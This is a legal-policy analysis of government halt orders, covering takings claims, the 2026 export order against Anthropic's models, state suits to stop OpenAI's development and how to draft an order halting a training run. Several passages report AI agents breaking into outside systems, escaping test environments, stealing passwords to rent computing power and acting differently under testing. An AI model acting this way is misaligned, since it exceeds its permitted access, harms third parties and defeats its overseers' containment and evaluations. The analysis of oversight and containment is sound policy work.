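Landlords have had more success with a claim against the federal eviction moratorium, although the Supreme Court had found that the CDC almost certainly lacked the power to impose it. They sued in the Court of Federal Claims, which hears most large money claims against the United States. The government, which had defended the moratorium as lawful for months, now argued that it owed no compensation because the moratorium was unauthorized. The court agreed and dismissed the case in 2022.

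The Federal Circuit, which hears appeals in such claims, revived *Darby Development Company, Inc. v. United States* by a 2–1 vote in August 2024. Prost (2024) accepted that the government owes compensation only for authorized acts, but held that an unlawful act can still be authorized for this purpose. An act is generally authorized if officials act within the normal scope of their duties, even if they misapply a statute in good faith, unless Congress has clearly prohibited what they did.

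Prost contrasted the landlords' case with *Hooe v. United States* (1910), in which a federal agency rented a building except for its basement and used the basement anyway. The owners could not recover the extra rent because Congress had expressly capped what the agency could pay. Congress had set no such limit on the CDC and had extended the moratorium by a month. Three Supreme Court justices had also found the agency's reading of the statute reasonable.

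The government also argued that the moratorium merely regulated landlords' relationship with tenants they had chosen. It cited *Yee v. City of Escondido* (1992), which held that rent control for mobile homes was not a physical taking. The majority thought *Cedar Point* was closer to this case, because the rules in *Yee* let an owner remove a tenant after six or twelve months' notice, while the CDC prohibited evictions for unpaid rent outright.

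Judge Timothy Dyk dissented, and he set out his objections again when the full Federal Circuit refused to rehear the case, *Darby Development Company, Inc. v. United States*, in June 2025. He cited more than a century of Supreme Court statements that officials who act without statutory authority cannot make the government liable for a taking. He argued that only Congress may commit public money, so an agency should not be able to create a huge debt by misreading a statute. Judge Raymond Chen voted against rehearing but called Dyk's reading of the precedents reasonable and asked the Supreme Court to settle the question.

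Dyk's rule has the odd result that the government would owe more for a lawful halt than for an unlawful one. But his concern about the budget is serious, since he estimates that the government's liability could exceed $50 billion.

The Supreme Court has not settled the question, because the government let its last deadline to appeal pass on November 3, 2025 (Poist, 2025, *DOJ Abandons Effort to Reverse Industry's Moratorium Lawsuit Win*). The 2024 ruling held only that the landlords had stated a valid claim, although Poist, writing for a landlords' association that supported the suit, describes it as a finding that the moratorium was an illegal taking.

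The two sides were negotiating a settlement by spring 2026. Associated Press' *Landlords want to be paid for pandemic losses* (2026) reported that over 1,500 plaintiffs hoped to recover up to $1.5 billion. A lawyer for the landlords told Multifamily Dive that the working figure was about $1 billion for roughly 1,800 landlords. He said the sides were still discussing how long the moratorium had effectively lasted, because crowded courts delayed evictions after it ended. Tenant advocates reply that landlords already benefited from $46.5 billion in federal rental aid. No settlement appears to have been made public by early December 2026.

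Landlords who sued states and cities have had less success. A federal judge in Seattle dismissed claims against state and city eviction bans because appeals courts generally do not treat landlord-tenant rules as physical takings, according to Law360's *Wash. Landlords' COVID-19 Eviction Moratorium Suit Tossed*. In another case, landlords told the Supreme Court that their claim would have survived under *Darby*, according to inversecondemnation's *Here's the latest in a case we've been following* (2025). A landlord's chance of compensation may therefore depend on which government banned the evictions.

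*Darby* would only partly help the owner of an idled factory. The owner could claim compensation even if the halt order exceeded the agency's statutory authority, but would still have to win under *Penn Central* because nobody else has occupied the factory.

### Offshore leases and the risk of new rules

Offshore drillers lease the seabed from the government, which can give them a breach-of-contract claim that other halted firms lack. In *Mobil Oil Exploration & Producing Southeast, Inc. v. United States* (2000), two companies held leases off North Carolina when a new statute, the Outer Banks Protection Act, barred the Interior Department from approving exploration there for at least 13 months. The Supreme Court held that the government had broken the leases and had to return the $156 million the companies had paid for them. The companies did not have to prove that they would have found oil.

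Century Exploration and Champion Exploration brought a similar claim after the 2010 spill. They had paid about $23.2 million for a Gulf of Mexico lease that took effect in 2008. In June 2010, the Interior Department began requiring leaseholders to assume, when calculating the worst spill a well could cause, that the well contained no drill pipe or tools to slow the oil. A larger estimated spill required a larger bond. The department also told Century to plan for a blowout lasting 120 days instead of 30. The companies argued that these demands made drilling financially impossible and sued for $684 million, according to McLernon (2013), in *US Owes Drilling Cos. $684M In Lease Row, Fed. Circ. Told*.

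The companies in *Century Exploration New Orleans, LLC v. United States* lost because of the wording of their lease. It required them to comply with future regulations under the Outer Continental Shelf Lands Act, but not with new statutes or new regulations under other laws. The court held that Interior had used its powers under that act, so the companies had agreed to bear the risk (Dyk, 2014). In *Mobil Oil*, by contrast, the department had relied on a new statute. The Supreme Court declined to hear Century's appeal in January 2015.

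The trial court had also rejected the claim under the sovereign acts doctrine, according to the Department of Justice's *Brief for the United States in Opposition* (2015). The doctrine generally protects the government from liability for breaking a contract when the breach results from a public and general measure. This defense suits an industry-wide moratorium better than an order aimed at one leaseholder.

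*Century* concerned the stricter requirements that followed the spill, not the drilling moratorium itself. Under the drilling statute, Interior must pay compensation if it cancels a lease because drilling would be too dangerous. But it normally cannot cancel until a suspension has lasted five years, far longer than a six-month moratorium.

### Why an unlawful halt often costs the government nothing

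A firm cannot sue the United States for money unless Congress has consented, a rule known as sovereign immunity. The Administrative Procedure Act gives consent only for relief "other than money damages", so a judge can cancel an unlawful halt but cannot order the agency to compensate the firm for its losses. The Tucker Act allows claims for money based on takings or contracts. The Federal Tort Claims Act allows suits over some wrongs by federal employees, but it excludes discretionary policy decisions, which almost certainly include a decision to halt an industry.

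These limits on compensation help a firm show irreparable harm when it seeks a preliminary injunction, because it may never recover the money it is losing. When the Supreme Court ended the eviction moratorium, it noted that landlords were losing rent with "no guarantee of eventual recovery". Some judges accept any significant loss that the firm can't recover, while others, especially in Washington, D.C., have often required that the loss also be severe for the business.

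*Darby* may weaken a halted firm's case for an injunction, because the government can now argue that a firm hurt by an unlawful order could seek compensation later. The same issue arose in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), after President Harry Truman seized most of the country's steel mills. The Supreme Court doubted that the companies could recover for an unlawful seizure and thought their losses would be hard to measure, so it did not make them wait for compensation. Most halted firms can still make a similar argument, because a *Penn Central* claim is a poor substitute for an injunction.

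The Court of Federal Claims cannot hear a claim while an earlier suit against the government over the same facts is pending in another court. A firm that first sues for an injunction may therefore have to finish or drop that suit before it claims compensation. It generally has six years to file the compensation claim.

### A 90-day halt in numbers

Suppose a federal agency shuts down a data center worth $1 billion for 90 days. The owner could have earned $1 million a day after costs by leasing it out, so the halt costs $90 million, or 9% of the data center's value. The owner also loses a customer whose contract would have earned another $40 million in profit.

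| Route | How the test applies | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Physical taking | Nobody else occupies the building | $0 |
| Total loss of value | The data center keeps about 91% of its value | $0 |
| *Penn Central* | A 9% loss from a short safety measure is probably too small | $0, or roughly $90 million if the owner somehow won |
| Contract | The government made the owner no promise | $0 |
| Tort | The halt was a policy decision | $0 |
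| APA judgment after the halt ends | The court can't award damages | $0 |
| Preliminary injunction on day 30 | The data center reopens 60 days early | $60 million of losses avoided |

Even a successful takings claim would probably leave out the $40 million, because courts usually measure a temporary taking by the property's rental value.

If the owner has a 40% chance of winning an injunction on day 30, seeking one is worth $24 million (0.4 × $60 million) before legal fees. A 5% chance of winning under *Penn Central* is worth $4.5 million (0.05 × $90 million), and the money might take years to arrive. The takings claim would need about a 27% chance of success to be worth as much as seeking the injunction.

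A two-year halt would cost $730 million in rent, or 73% of the data center's original value, while the computers inside aged. The owner would have a serious *Penn Central* claim, especially given Stevens's remark about moratoria longer than a year. The claim could still fail, since the brickmaker in *Hadacheck* lost more than 90% of his property's value and received no compensation.

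## Halts aimed at AI developers up to December 2026

Governments have seldom used halt orders against AI developers. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department barred foreigners from using two of Anthropic's models, and the company responded by switching them off for everyone. In September Florida asked a court to stop OpenAI from developing new models without outside approval. As of early December 2026, no government appears to have ordered a developer to stop a training run.

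### The order to Anthropic

Fable 5 is a version of Anthropic's Mythos 5 model with extra safeguards against misuse, such as hacking. Anthropic released it to the general public in June 2026 and kept Mythos 5 for a limited group. Thubron reported in *A legal tech startup is suing the US government* that Fable 5 had been available for three days when the Commerce Department acted on June 12. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that the company now needed a licence to export either model or to give any foreign national access, even inside the United States. Mondaq reported that Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply.

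Lutnick used an is-informed letter, an individual order that the Commerce Department normally keeps confidential. The department has sent such letters fairly regularly to American companies that export chips and chipmaking equipment to China. The letters usually concern particular customers, and Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls the breadth of the order to Anthropic unprecedented.

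Anthropic could not reliably tell its foreign users from its American ones, so it switched both models off for all customers. The order also covered the company's foreign employees. Other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available. The order was the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model on national security grounds, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*.

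Anthropic negotiated instead of suing. On June 26 the government let it offer Mythos 5 to a small set of vetted users, and on June 30, 18 days after the letter, Commerce lifted the controls on both models. In the meantime, Anthropic changed its privacy policy to say it might collect users' citizenship and nationality. If the company can now check nationality, a similar future order might cut off only foreigners.

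The order stopped access but did not prohibit training, so Anthropic could legally have trained a successor to Fable 5 throughout those 18 days. The ban on foreign employees came closest to interfering with that work, because researchers who may not use a model will struggle to improve it, but American citizens and permanent residents could keep working.

Privacy regulators have come closer to restricting training itself. In July 2024 Brazil's data protection authority ordered Meta to stop using Brazilians' personal data to train AI, though Meta could still train on other data. The authority lifted the order at the end of August, after Meta agreed to tell users more clearly how they could object.

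### Two accounts of the risk

Most of what the public knows about the government's reasons is second-hand. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, recounts that another company had reported "jailbreaking" Mythos (getting around its safeguards) in a way that alarmed officials. Anthropic replied that the problem was narrow, that other companies' models could do the same things, and that it had received no detailed written support for the government's position. A security researcher who had seen the underlying work denied that it was a jailbreak and called it defensive research.

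A later press report gave a different reason. Officials supposedly feared that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos and might copy its abilities by training another model on its answers, a technique called distillation. The report relies on a single source, and Anthropic says officials never raised the issue.

The order fits neither danger well. If the danger was criminals jailbreaking the model, American criminals could do that too, and the order did not cover them. If the danger was copying by a Chinese group, a ban on foreign access makes more sense, but it is hard to see why it had to include Canadians, Britons and Anthropic's staff. The government might answer that a Chinese group can easily pose as a British customer, but nobody has published a document in which it made that argument.

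Hoefer thinks the dispute is about what should trigger a control. In its defence, Anthropic assumes that officials should restrict a model only if it gives an adversary something not already available elsewhere. The alternative is to restrict any model with a dangerous ability, whatever competitors offer. Hoefer considers this second approach more defensible than its critics admit, because a government cannot take an ability back once it has spread. But this approach would also have covered comparable models from other companies, and Commerce restricted only Anthropic's. Some observers suspected that officials had singled out the company because of an earlier quarrel with the Pentagon.

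### Is answering a prompt an export?

In the letter, Commerce cited two provisions. The first, 15 C.F.R. 744.22, covers exports for military-intelligence purposes to users from specified countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela. Commerce applied it to foreigners of every nationality and did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models served. The second, 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. This provision suits a new AI model better, but Commerce still had to show that someone was exporting the technology.

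When a user asks Fable 5 a question, the user receives text, while the model's weights, the learned numbers needed to run it, stay on servers that Anthropic controls. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that this exchange probably falls outside the export rules, at least for foreigners in the United States. Under those rules, releasing controlled technology or its source code to a foreigner in the United States counts as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. The Commerce Department explained in 2016 that merely having potential access to technology is not a release. It has also treated cloud computing as a service that the rules do not cover.

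Commerce's best reply is that distillation can copy some of a model's abilities without access to the weights, and Anthropic itself has complained that Chinese laboratories do this. The Harvard essay responds with an analogy to ordinary software. The rules on deemed exports exclude the version of a program that a computer runs, even though programmers can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. The analogy is good but incomplete, because distillation may recover much more of a model's value than reverse engineering does from most programs.

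The law professor Alan Rozenshtein has suggested another theory, under which a single answer from a model could count as controlled technology if it contained information necessary to make a controlled item. The theory would cover an answer that explained how to build a missile part. But Lutnick's letter restricted the models as a whole and did not identify any such answers.

Anthropic might also have relied on an exception for software that a company has already disseminated widely. That defence is hard to reconcile with its stronger argument, because if users never receive the model, Anthropic has not disseminated it.

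Commerce probably had a stronger case about some of Anthropic's employees. Letting a foreign engineer work directly with the weights is probably a release, because it gives the engineer access to the technology itself. The people who run training may need that access. A narrower letter could bar foreign staff from handling an unfinished model's weights, which would slow a company that employs many foreign researchers.

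Other legal bases have their own problems. The Biden administration had planned a control category for model weights, but the Trump administration rescinded that rule in May 2025. The Treasury's sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud services, but they rest on the 1977 emergency-powers statute, which protects "informational materials." In *Learning Resources*, the Supreme Court held that this statute does not authorize tariffs.

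### A statute that blocks most judicial review

If Anthropic had sued, it would have wanted to argue that Commerce gave almost no facts and applied a rule about a few countries to every country. Similar arguments defeated the offshore wind orders under arbitrary-and-capricious review, but Congress has exempted export controls from that review. Under 50 U.S.C. 4821, the APA's provisions on rulemaking, hearings and judicial review do not apply to Commerce's actions under the 2018 Act.

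Despite this exemption, a company can still claim in court that an order violates the Constitution or that the department acted outside the statute altogether. An earlier export law made the Commerce Secretary's penalty decisions final, but the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., still ruled against the Secretary in *Dart v. United States* (1988). He had reversed an administrative judge's decision when the law let him only affirm, modify or vacate it.

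Few claims of this kind succeed. In *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* (2025), the Supreme Court called such a claim "essentially a Hail Mary pass" and required the challenger to show that the agency had violated a specific statutory prohibition. Commerce's reading of "release" is strained, but a judge could think it wrong and still find that Commerce violated no specific prohibition. *Loper Bright* would then have helped Anthropic much less than it helps a firm that can sue under the APA.

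A due process claim based on *Ralls*, which concerned wind farm sites near a Navy training area, might have been stronger. Anthropic had 90 minutes and said it received no detailed explanation. The government would have argued that the danger was urgent and that Anthropic could respond afterwards, as airlines do when the FAA grounds their aircraft. Even if Anthropic had won, a court might only have ordered the department to hear the company's response.

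### Legion's lawsuit

The only company known to have challenged the order in court was Legion, an Anthropic customer in San Jose that makes software for lawyers. Legion employs developers in Canada who lost access to Fable 5. On June 23 it filed *Legion Legaltech v. United States* in the federal trial court in Washington, D.C. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) reported that Legion claimed a contractual right to use the model and argued that Commerce had exceeded the export-control statute. According to CNA's *Legal tech firm sues US over order limiting foreign access*, the company asked the court to "vacate and set aside" the directive and planned to request a preliminary order against enforcement.

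Legion probably had standing. It was not the target of the order, but the order directly barred its Canadian developers from using the model. Its argument was weaker for its American staff, who lost access because Anthropic chose to switch off the model for everyone. Legion's request to set the order aside was a bigger problem, because that remedy comes from the Administrative Procedure Act.

Legion told the court that its harm was "immediate, irreparable and existential", arguing that a software company cannot regain ground it loses to competitors, according to Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models*. A judge would have had reason to doubt that the harm was existential, because Legion had used Fable 5 for three days at most and could still use Anthropic's other models.

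No judge ruled on Legion's challenge to the controls. Commerce lifted them a week after Legion sued, and the company then dropped its claims (Sawicki, 2026, *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*). Legion could have argued that the case was not moot because Commerce might issue the same order again. Its chief executive, Arthur Rothrock, had asked what would stop the government from doing the same to OpenAI. But Legion was a small firm that had its software back, and it had little to gain by paying lawyers to settle the question for others.

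### What judges made of another security claim

Courts have examined the government's security claims against Anthropic in a different dispute. Early in 2026, Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The administration designated the company a supply-chain risk, told all federal agencies to stop using its products, and banned defense contractors from doing any business with it. Anthropic could still develop models and sell them to other customers.

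In August, Judge Rita Lin of the federal trial court in San Francisco struck down the designation. In her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), she called the record behind the government's actions "slim." She also wrote that an empty appeal to national security "is not a blank check" to punish and retaliate, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026).

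A month later, a divided panel of the federal appeals court in Washington ruled that security concerns justified the Pentagon in excluding Claude from its supply chain, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security Risk Suit Against DOD*. Anthropic has asked the court to reconsider. The rulings may differ because the measures did. The military has good reason to choose its own suppliers, but the ban that Lin considered also covered contractors' non-military business with Anthropic. The export order resembles that wider ban more than a purchasing decision. However, a judge reviewing an export order might never consider whether the record was slim.

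### Executive Order 14409 and informal requests

Ten days before Lutnick's letter, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set up a voluntary system for testing advanced models. A developer may give the government a model before release, and officials may take up to 30 days to review it for cyber and other security risks. The order states that it creates no mandatory licensing, pre-clearance or permits. Anthropic had let officials preview its model before release, but three days after Fable 5 came out, the company needed a licence anyway.

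The two measures do not formally conflict, because the President disclaimed licensing only under the new system and Commerce used a power that Congress had already given it. Still, the disclaimer gives developers little reassurance, because the government can now ask for a voluntary delay and companies have seen what may follow if they refuse. According to press reports cited by Mondaq, the administration asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 first to a small group of approved organizations while officials reviewed security concerns. As with the FDA's request to Sarepta, a company that agrees to such a request has no order to challenge.

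### Florida's motion against OpenAI

Florida is trying to stop AI development itself. Its attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on June 1, 2026, after prosecutors read the ChatGPT logs of the man accused of killing two people at Florida State University in 2025. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) names Altman and five OpenAI entities, and its claims include deceptive and unfair trade practices, negligence, defective design and public nuisance. OpenAI moved the case to federal court, but a judge sent it back to state court in Highlands County in September, according to Mealey's *Judge Sends Florida's Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court* (2026).

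On September 28, Uthmeier asked the county's circuit court for a temporary injunction. Most of his requests concern ChatGPT's users, such as a ban on offering it to minors in Florida. The broadest request would bar OpenAI from developing any AI model without independent third-party safeguards and approval, according to WLRN's *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI* (2026).

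Uthmeier relies on the Florida Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act. Tom's Hardware's *Florida attorney general asks judge to bar OpenAI from developing new AI* explains that, on his reading, the state needs to show only a "clear legal right" to relief, which it can do by proving it is likely to win. If the judge agrees, Florida would not also have to show irreparable harm, which federal courts require under *Winter*.

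Florida is at a disadvantage compared with the Commerce Department because it has to persuade a judge before anything stops, so every week of delay favours OpenAI. Commerce's order took effect at once, and Anthropic would have had to persuade a judge to suspend it.

#### OpenAI's own warnings

Much of Florida's evidence comes from OpenAI. Altman had told the UN Security Council that the company "should not train models" without an extremely strong case that people can keep them under control. Paul Christiano, a new member of OpenAI's board, had written that there was a meaningful risk of a catastrophic loss of control in the very near term, and thought the company was not on track to reduce that risk to an acceptable level. The motion also cites the July attack in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Engadget's *Florida AG requests emergency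 order to stop OpenAI model development* reported that Uthmeier called the state's request a rare one that "the Defendants themselves have publicly endorsed".

These statements make it hard for OpenAI to call the danger imaginary, because its own leaders have described the risk that Florida wants to prevent. The offshore wind developers, by contrast, could point out that the government had cleared their projects. But OpenAI's leaders did not endorse this injunction. The company says it wants rules for "the entire AI industry — not just one company", and its leaders could sincerely believe that stopping one developer would only let its rivals catch up.

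The warnings are also weak evidence that OpenAI deceived anyone. Florida can argue that the company described ChatGPT as safe while its leaders feared disaster, but a judge could remedy that by ordering OpenAI to change its advertising. To justify a ban on development, Florida probably has to use its consumer protection law in a much less familiar way and show that building a dangerous model is itself an unfair trade practice, even before anyone in Florida can use the model.

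OpenAI had already paused training of its most capable models when Uthmeier filed the motion. The pause weakens his case for urgency, but the company can end it whenever it is satisfied with its own safeguards, and Florida wants someone else to make that decision.

#### Reach beyond Florida

According to Tom's Hardware, the provision that Florida cites makes an injunction "effective throughout the state". OpenAI has its headquarters in California and can train models in data centers outside Florida. A court with jurisdiction over a company can sometimes order it to act elsewhere, so the data centers' location does not automatically defeat the motion. But the judge would need to find that this statute allows an order that reaches beyond Florida, and OpenAI would argue that one state may not regulate an industry in the other 49.

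Florida would be safer asking the court to keep models that lack outside approval off the Florida market. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court let California ban the sale of certain pork even though nearly all the affected farms were in other states. But such a ban would have much less effect on training. About 7% of Americans live in Florida, and OpenAI might rather lose those customers for a while than stop developing models for everyone else.

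The request is also vague, and Florida's court rules require an injunction to describe in reasonable detail what it forbids. A judge would have to decide who counts as an independent third party, what that party must check and whether a minor update to ChatGPT is a new model. An unclear injunction would be hard to enforce, as the drilling firms found when their contempt claim failed.

OpenAI could add that Florida's lawmakers have not authorized a halt like this. Hindustan Times reported that an AI bill of rights, with new protections for consumers and minors, passed the state senate in 2026 but died in the house, whose speaker thought the federal government should regulate AI. That bill was not about halting development, so its failure is only weak evidence of the legislature's view of a halt. The President's December 2025 order calling for a single, light national standard does not block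 the lawsuit, because an executive order cannot by itself override state law.

The motion was still pending in mid-November, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*.

### Later lawsuits that seek a halt

On October 14 eight more states, including Iowa, Arizona and Montana, sued OpenAI separately in their own courts under consumer protection laws. Some of them want to restrict the development of self-improving models unless OpenAI can show that the models are aligned with human values, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). This condition is narrower than Florida's because it covers only self-improving models. However, OpenAI could argue that such an order would amount to a permanent ban, because researchers have no agreed test for alignment.

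On November 12, four nonprofit groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI unit in a California state court in San Francisco (Irreplaceable Education Fund, *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, 2026). They want a judge to stop all five from developing or deploying new models, according to Boston 25 News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*. An order covering all five would address OpenAI's objection to an order against one company, although developers outside the lawsuit could continue.

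As private plaintiffs, the groups must first prove that the companies harmed them. They say they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the dangers of AI. California's supreme court accepted a similar argument from a medical association in 2023, so their claim to standing is credible. They will have a harder time persuading a trial judge to halt most of an industry under a general law on unfair competition.

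States have won large remedies under such broad laws. In August 2026 New Mexico obtained a $567 million public-nuisance order against Meta, on top of a $375 million jury penalty, according to Tom's Hardware's *Florida seeks court ruling to officially classify Sam Altman and ChatGPT*. New Mexico sued over a product already on the market, while the plaintiffs seeking to stop AI development are asking judges to act largely on predictions about models that do not yet exist.

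## Drafting an order to stop a training run

Court rulings on halt orders in other industries show roughly what an order to stop a training run would need. An official drafting one would have to settle nine points. Three hypothetical orders show which points are hardest to settle for AI: a moratorium on all training above a set size, a 60-day halt on a single developer after an incident, and a hold under a licensing statute that Congress has not passed.

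### Nine checks before signing

1. Power: cite a statute that clearly allows this kind of halt. The CDC had only the words "other measures" to rely on in *Alabama Realtors*, and it lost.
2. Findings: put the facts in the order itself. BOEM's August 2025 order to Revolution Wind contained almost none.
3. Fit: stop the activity that causes the danger. The December wind orders cited rotating turbines but stopped construction.
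4. Alternatives: name the milder measures and explain why they are not enough. The judge in *Hornbeck* saw no sign that the Interior Secretary had considered any.
5. Duration: set an end date, and require new findings for an extension. Michigan's emergency law failed partly because it had no time limit.
6. Exit condition: choose a test that an outsider can check. Airlines got the 737-9 back in about three weeks because they only had to pass an inspection.
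7. Hearing: let the firm answer first, or within days if waiting would be dangerous. Hesse skipped this step for Biblis B, a reactor that was not running.
8. Review: name the court that will hear a challenge, and prepare an unclassified record, which *Ralls* entitles the firm to see.
9. Payment: decide in advance who bears the loss. Germany's 2011 phase-out law left this open for some investments, and the government spent almost ten years in disputes.

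An official who fails on power has to go to Congress. Most of the other mistakes can be fixed by issuing a better order.

### How a training run differs from a rig or a reactor

Developers regularly save copies of an unfinished model, called checkpoints, so that a hardware failure does not ruin the run. Suppose a developer uses 100,000 accelerators (chips built for AI computation) that cost $2 an hour each, and saves a checkpoint every hour. An abrupt stop would waste at most $200,000 of work. The small loss helps the government when a judge weighs the hardships. But a halt removes less of the danger than it would in other industries, because a saved model can be copied and training can resume in another building or country. The order should therefore cover the company, its affiliates and every copy of the model's weights, wherever it is stored.

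The developer holds most of the evidence. An inspector can examine a cracked engine mount, but only the developer has full logs of what an unfinished model did. Much of what the public knows about the escapes of summer 2026 came from the companies. MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* lists disclosures by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta that their models had broken into outside systems. If a regulator halts whichever company discloses an incident, companies will disclose fewer of them, so the law needs to require companies to report incidents before it gives the regulator the power to stop training runs.

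The feared harm may also never have happened before. *State Farm* does not require an agency to wait for a disaster, but an agency that fears a loss of control over AI would have to argue from smaller incidents and laboratory tests.

Earlier halts are only partial analogies for an order to stop a training run. The drilling moratorium resembles a moratorium on training because in both cases a failure at one company raises doubts about others doing similar work. But the Interior Department had a statute that expressly allowed it to suspend drilling, and it was responding to a blowout that had already happened.

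The government has to justify an order to stop a training run, because there is no licence it can suspend instead. Regulators can ground aircraft or close reactors on the basis of doubt, which makes those regimes attractive models for AI. It seems fair to ask AI developers to resolve doubts about their systems, since they know them better than anyone else does, but no federal standard defines a safe training run.

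A drug trial is probably the closest match to a training run. The company holds the evidence, nobody fully knows the effects in advance, and testing moves from small doses to larger ones. But a trial mostly endangers people who agreed to take part, while an escaped model could harm people who had never heard of it. AI tests are also less reliable, because a model may behave differently when it detects a test.

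### What the idle hardware costs

At $2 an hour each, 100,000 accelerators cost $4.8 million a day, or $432 million over 90 days. The developer loses less if the hardware can do other work, such as answering customers' questions or training a permitted model. If *N* is the number of accelerators, *p* the hourly price of each, *D* the length of the halt in days and *s* the share of the hardware's value that other work recovers, the loss is 24*NpD*(1 − *s*).

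The share *s* depends on who else has to stop. A single halted developer can probably find other uses for most of its hardware. If every large developer stops at once, much more computing power comes onto the rental market and its price falls. The table uses guesses of 80% for the individual order and 30% for the moratorium.

| Halt | Cost of the hardware | Share recovered | Loss per developer |
|---|---|---|---|
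| 60-day individual order | $288 million | 80% | $58 million |
| 90-day moratorium | $432 million | 30% | $302 million |
| 90-day moratorium, no other work possible | $432 million | 0% | $432 million |

A 90-day moratorium that stopped five developers of this size would cost them about $1.5 billion at the 30% rate. To justify that cost, it would have to cut the chance of a $100 billion disaster by about 1.5 percentage points, compared with about 0.06 points for the individual order. A judge would not do this arithmetic, and nobody can measure such probabilities well, but the comparison shows how much more evidence a moratorium needs.

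These figures leave out delayed sales and the loss of a lead over competitors. A developer asking for an injunction would stress the loss of its lead, because money cannot easily restore it. That argument is strongest against an order that stops only that developer, since its rivals keep training. Under a moratorium, its American rivals have stopped too, so it would have to point to foreign ones.

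### A 90-day moratorium above 10^25 operations

Suppose the Commerce Secretary orders every company to halt, for 90 days, any training run that uses more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The Secretary would probably lack the legal authority to do this. Executive Order 14409 set up only voluntary reviews. The 1977 emergency-powers statute covers transactions in which foreigners have an interest, and the export-control statute would let an American company keep training with American staff.

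The government might rely on the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the President allocate "materials, services, and facilities" for national defense. Those words cover reserving computing power for the military much more naturally than they cover a ban on using accelerators for any training. A judge would probably want clearer language from Congress before letting the executive stop a whole industry.

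The Secretary would also have to explain the threshold of 10^25 operations, as the 500-foot line needed explaining in 2010. Computing power is easy to count and roughly tracks a model's abilities, but it doesn't measure danger. A cluster of 100,000 accelerators would pass the threshold in less than three days, for about $14 million, if each performed 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, a plausible rate for Nvidia's H100 chip. The order could therefore stop companies far smaller than OpenAI or Anthropic, and the Secretary would have to say why they are dangerous.

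In the findings, the Secretary could cite the escapes at three developers as evidence of a shared weakness, like the pylon design the DC-10s shared. That would be a stronger argument than any the Interior Department made about the other rigs. But MeriTalk describes models reaching the internet during tests, from environments that should have contained them. Those failures justify better containment more clearly than they justify stopping all training.

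The Secretary could issue a narrower order that stops only the stages of training that use tools, or allows those stages only on computers with no outside connection. In the first stage, a language model usually learns to predict text and takes no actions. In later stages, it may practise tasks with tools such as a web browser or a command line. A government that feared the model's abilities regardless of who controlled it could argue that the first stage must also stop because it creates those abilities, but it would need different findings to support that argument.

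The draft also needs a condition for ending the halt, because its 90 days end whether or not developers have fixed anything. It could let each developer resume once an outside tester confirmed that the developer's models could not leave their test environment. This would spare careful companies, which the 2010 drilling order failed to do.

The Secretary would have to claim good cause for skipping public comments, and could invite them afterwards. A developer could then ask a single trial judge for a preliminary injunction. If the judge granted it on day 30, the developer would avoid about $202 million of the $302 million loss. After *CASA*, its competitors might have to sue as well to get the same relief.

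### A 60-day order after an incident

Suppose that on March 3 a model still in training at one developer uses stolen passwords to rent computers from an outside cloud company, and logs at both companies record it. On March 6 a regulator orders the developer to stop that training run, and any training that starts from its checkpoints, for 60 days. The developer must preserve the weights and logs but may use its hardware for other models.

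This order has far better findings. The regulator could check the developer's account against the cloud company's logs, and the order stops only the model involved. The developer's best objection would be that it had already closed the gap. If its engineers cancelled the passwords and cut the outside connection on March 4, the regulator has to explain why training should stay stopped for the next two months. On March 6 it could reasonably answer that it does not yet know why the model did this, but that answer would be weak by late April.

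The order could let training resume once the model passes a repeat of the exercise run by an outside tester. If the model does not escape in any of 300 independent attempts, the tester can be 95% confident that the escape rate under those conditions is below about 1%. The result is weak evidence about other conditions, and 1% may be too high for a model that will perform the task millions of times. Even so, the developer would have a definite target, and a judge could check whether it had been met.

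The hearing could take place on March 9, three days after the order. It would probably be more useful than most hearings, because the developer knows more about the incident than the regulator does. The regulator should have to make new findings to extend the order past May 5.

The order lacks a legal basis because no federal statute clearly lets an agency stop a training run after an incident. A state attorney general would first have to persuade a judge, as Florida's is trying to do. Congress could grant that power in a short emergency clause and send challenges directly to an appeals court. It could also promise to pay the developer's net losses if that court found the order unlawful. On the assumptions above, the payment would cost at most $58 million, and the promise might make a judge less worried about leaving the order in force during the lawsuit.

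### A hold under a licensing statute

The last draft assumes that Congress has required a licence for runs above a certain size. A developer must file a plan 30 days before starting a run and report test results at agreed points during it. The regulator can impose a hold if the file has too little information to judge whether the developer can contain the model. It must give written reasons within five days and reply to the developer's answer within 30 days.

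A bill in Congress sets a similar timetable for releasing models. The American AI Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on November 10, would give the National Security Agency 30 days to review a powerful model, with a possible 30-day extension. According to MeriTalk, the developer would generally have to follow the agency's recommendations before deploying the model, but could deploy it without doing so if the government missed its deadline.

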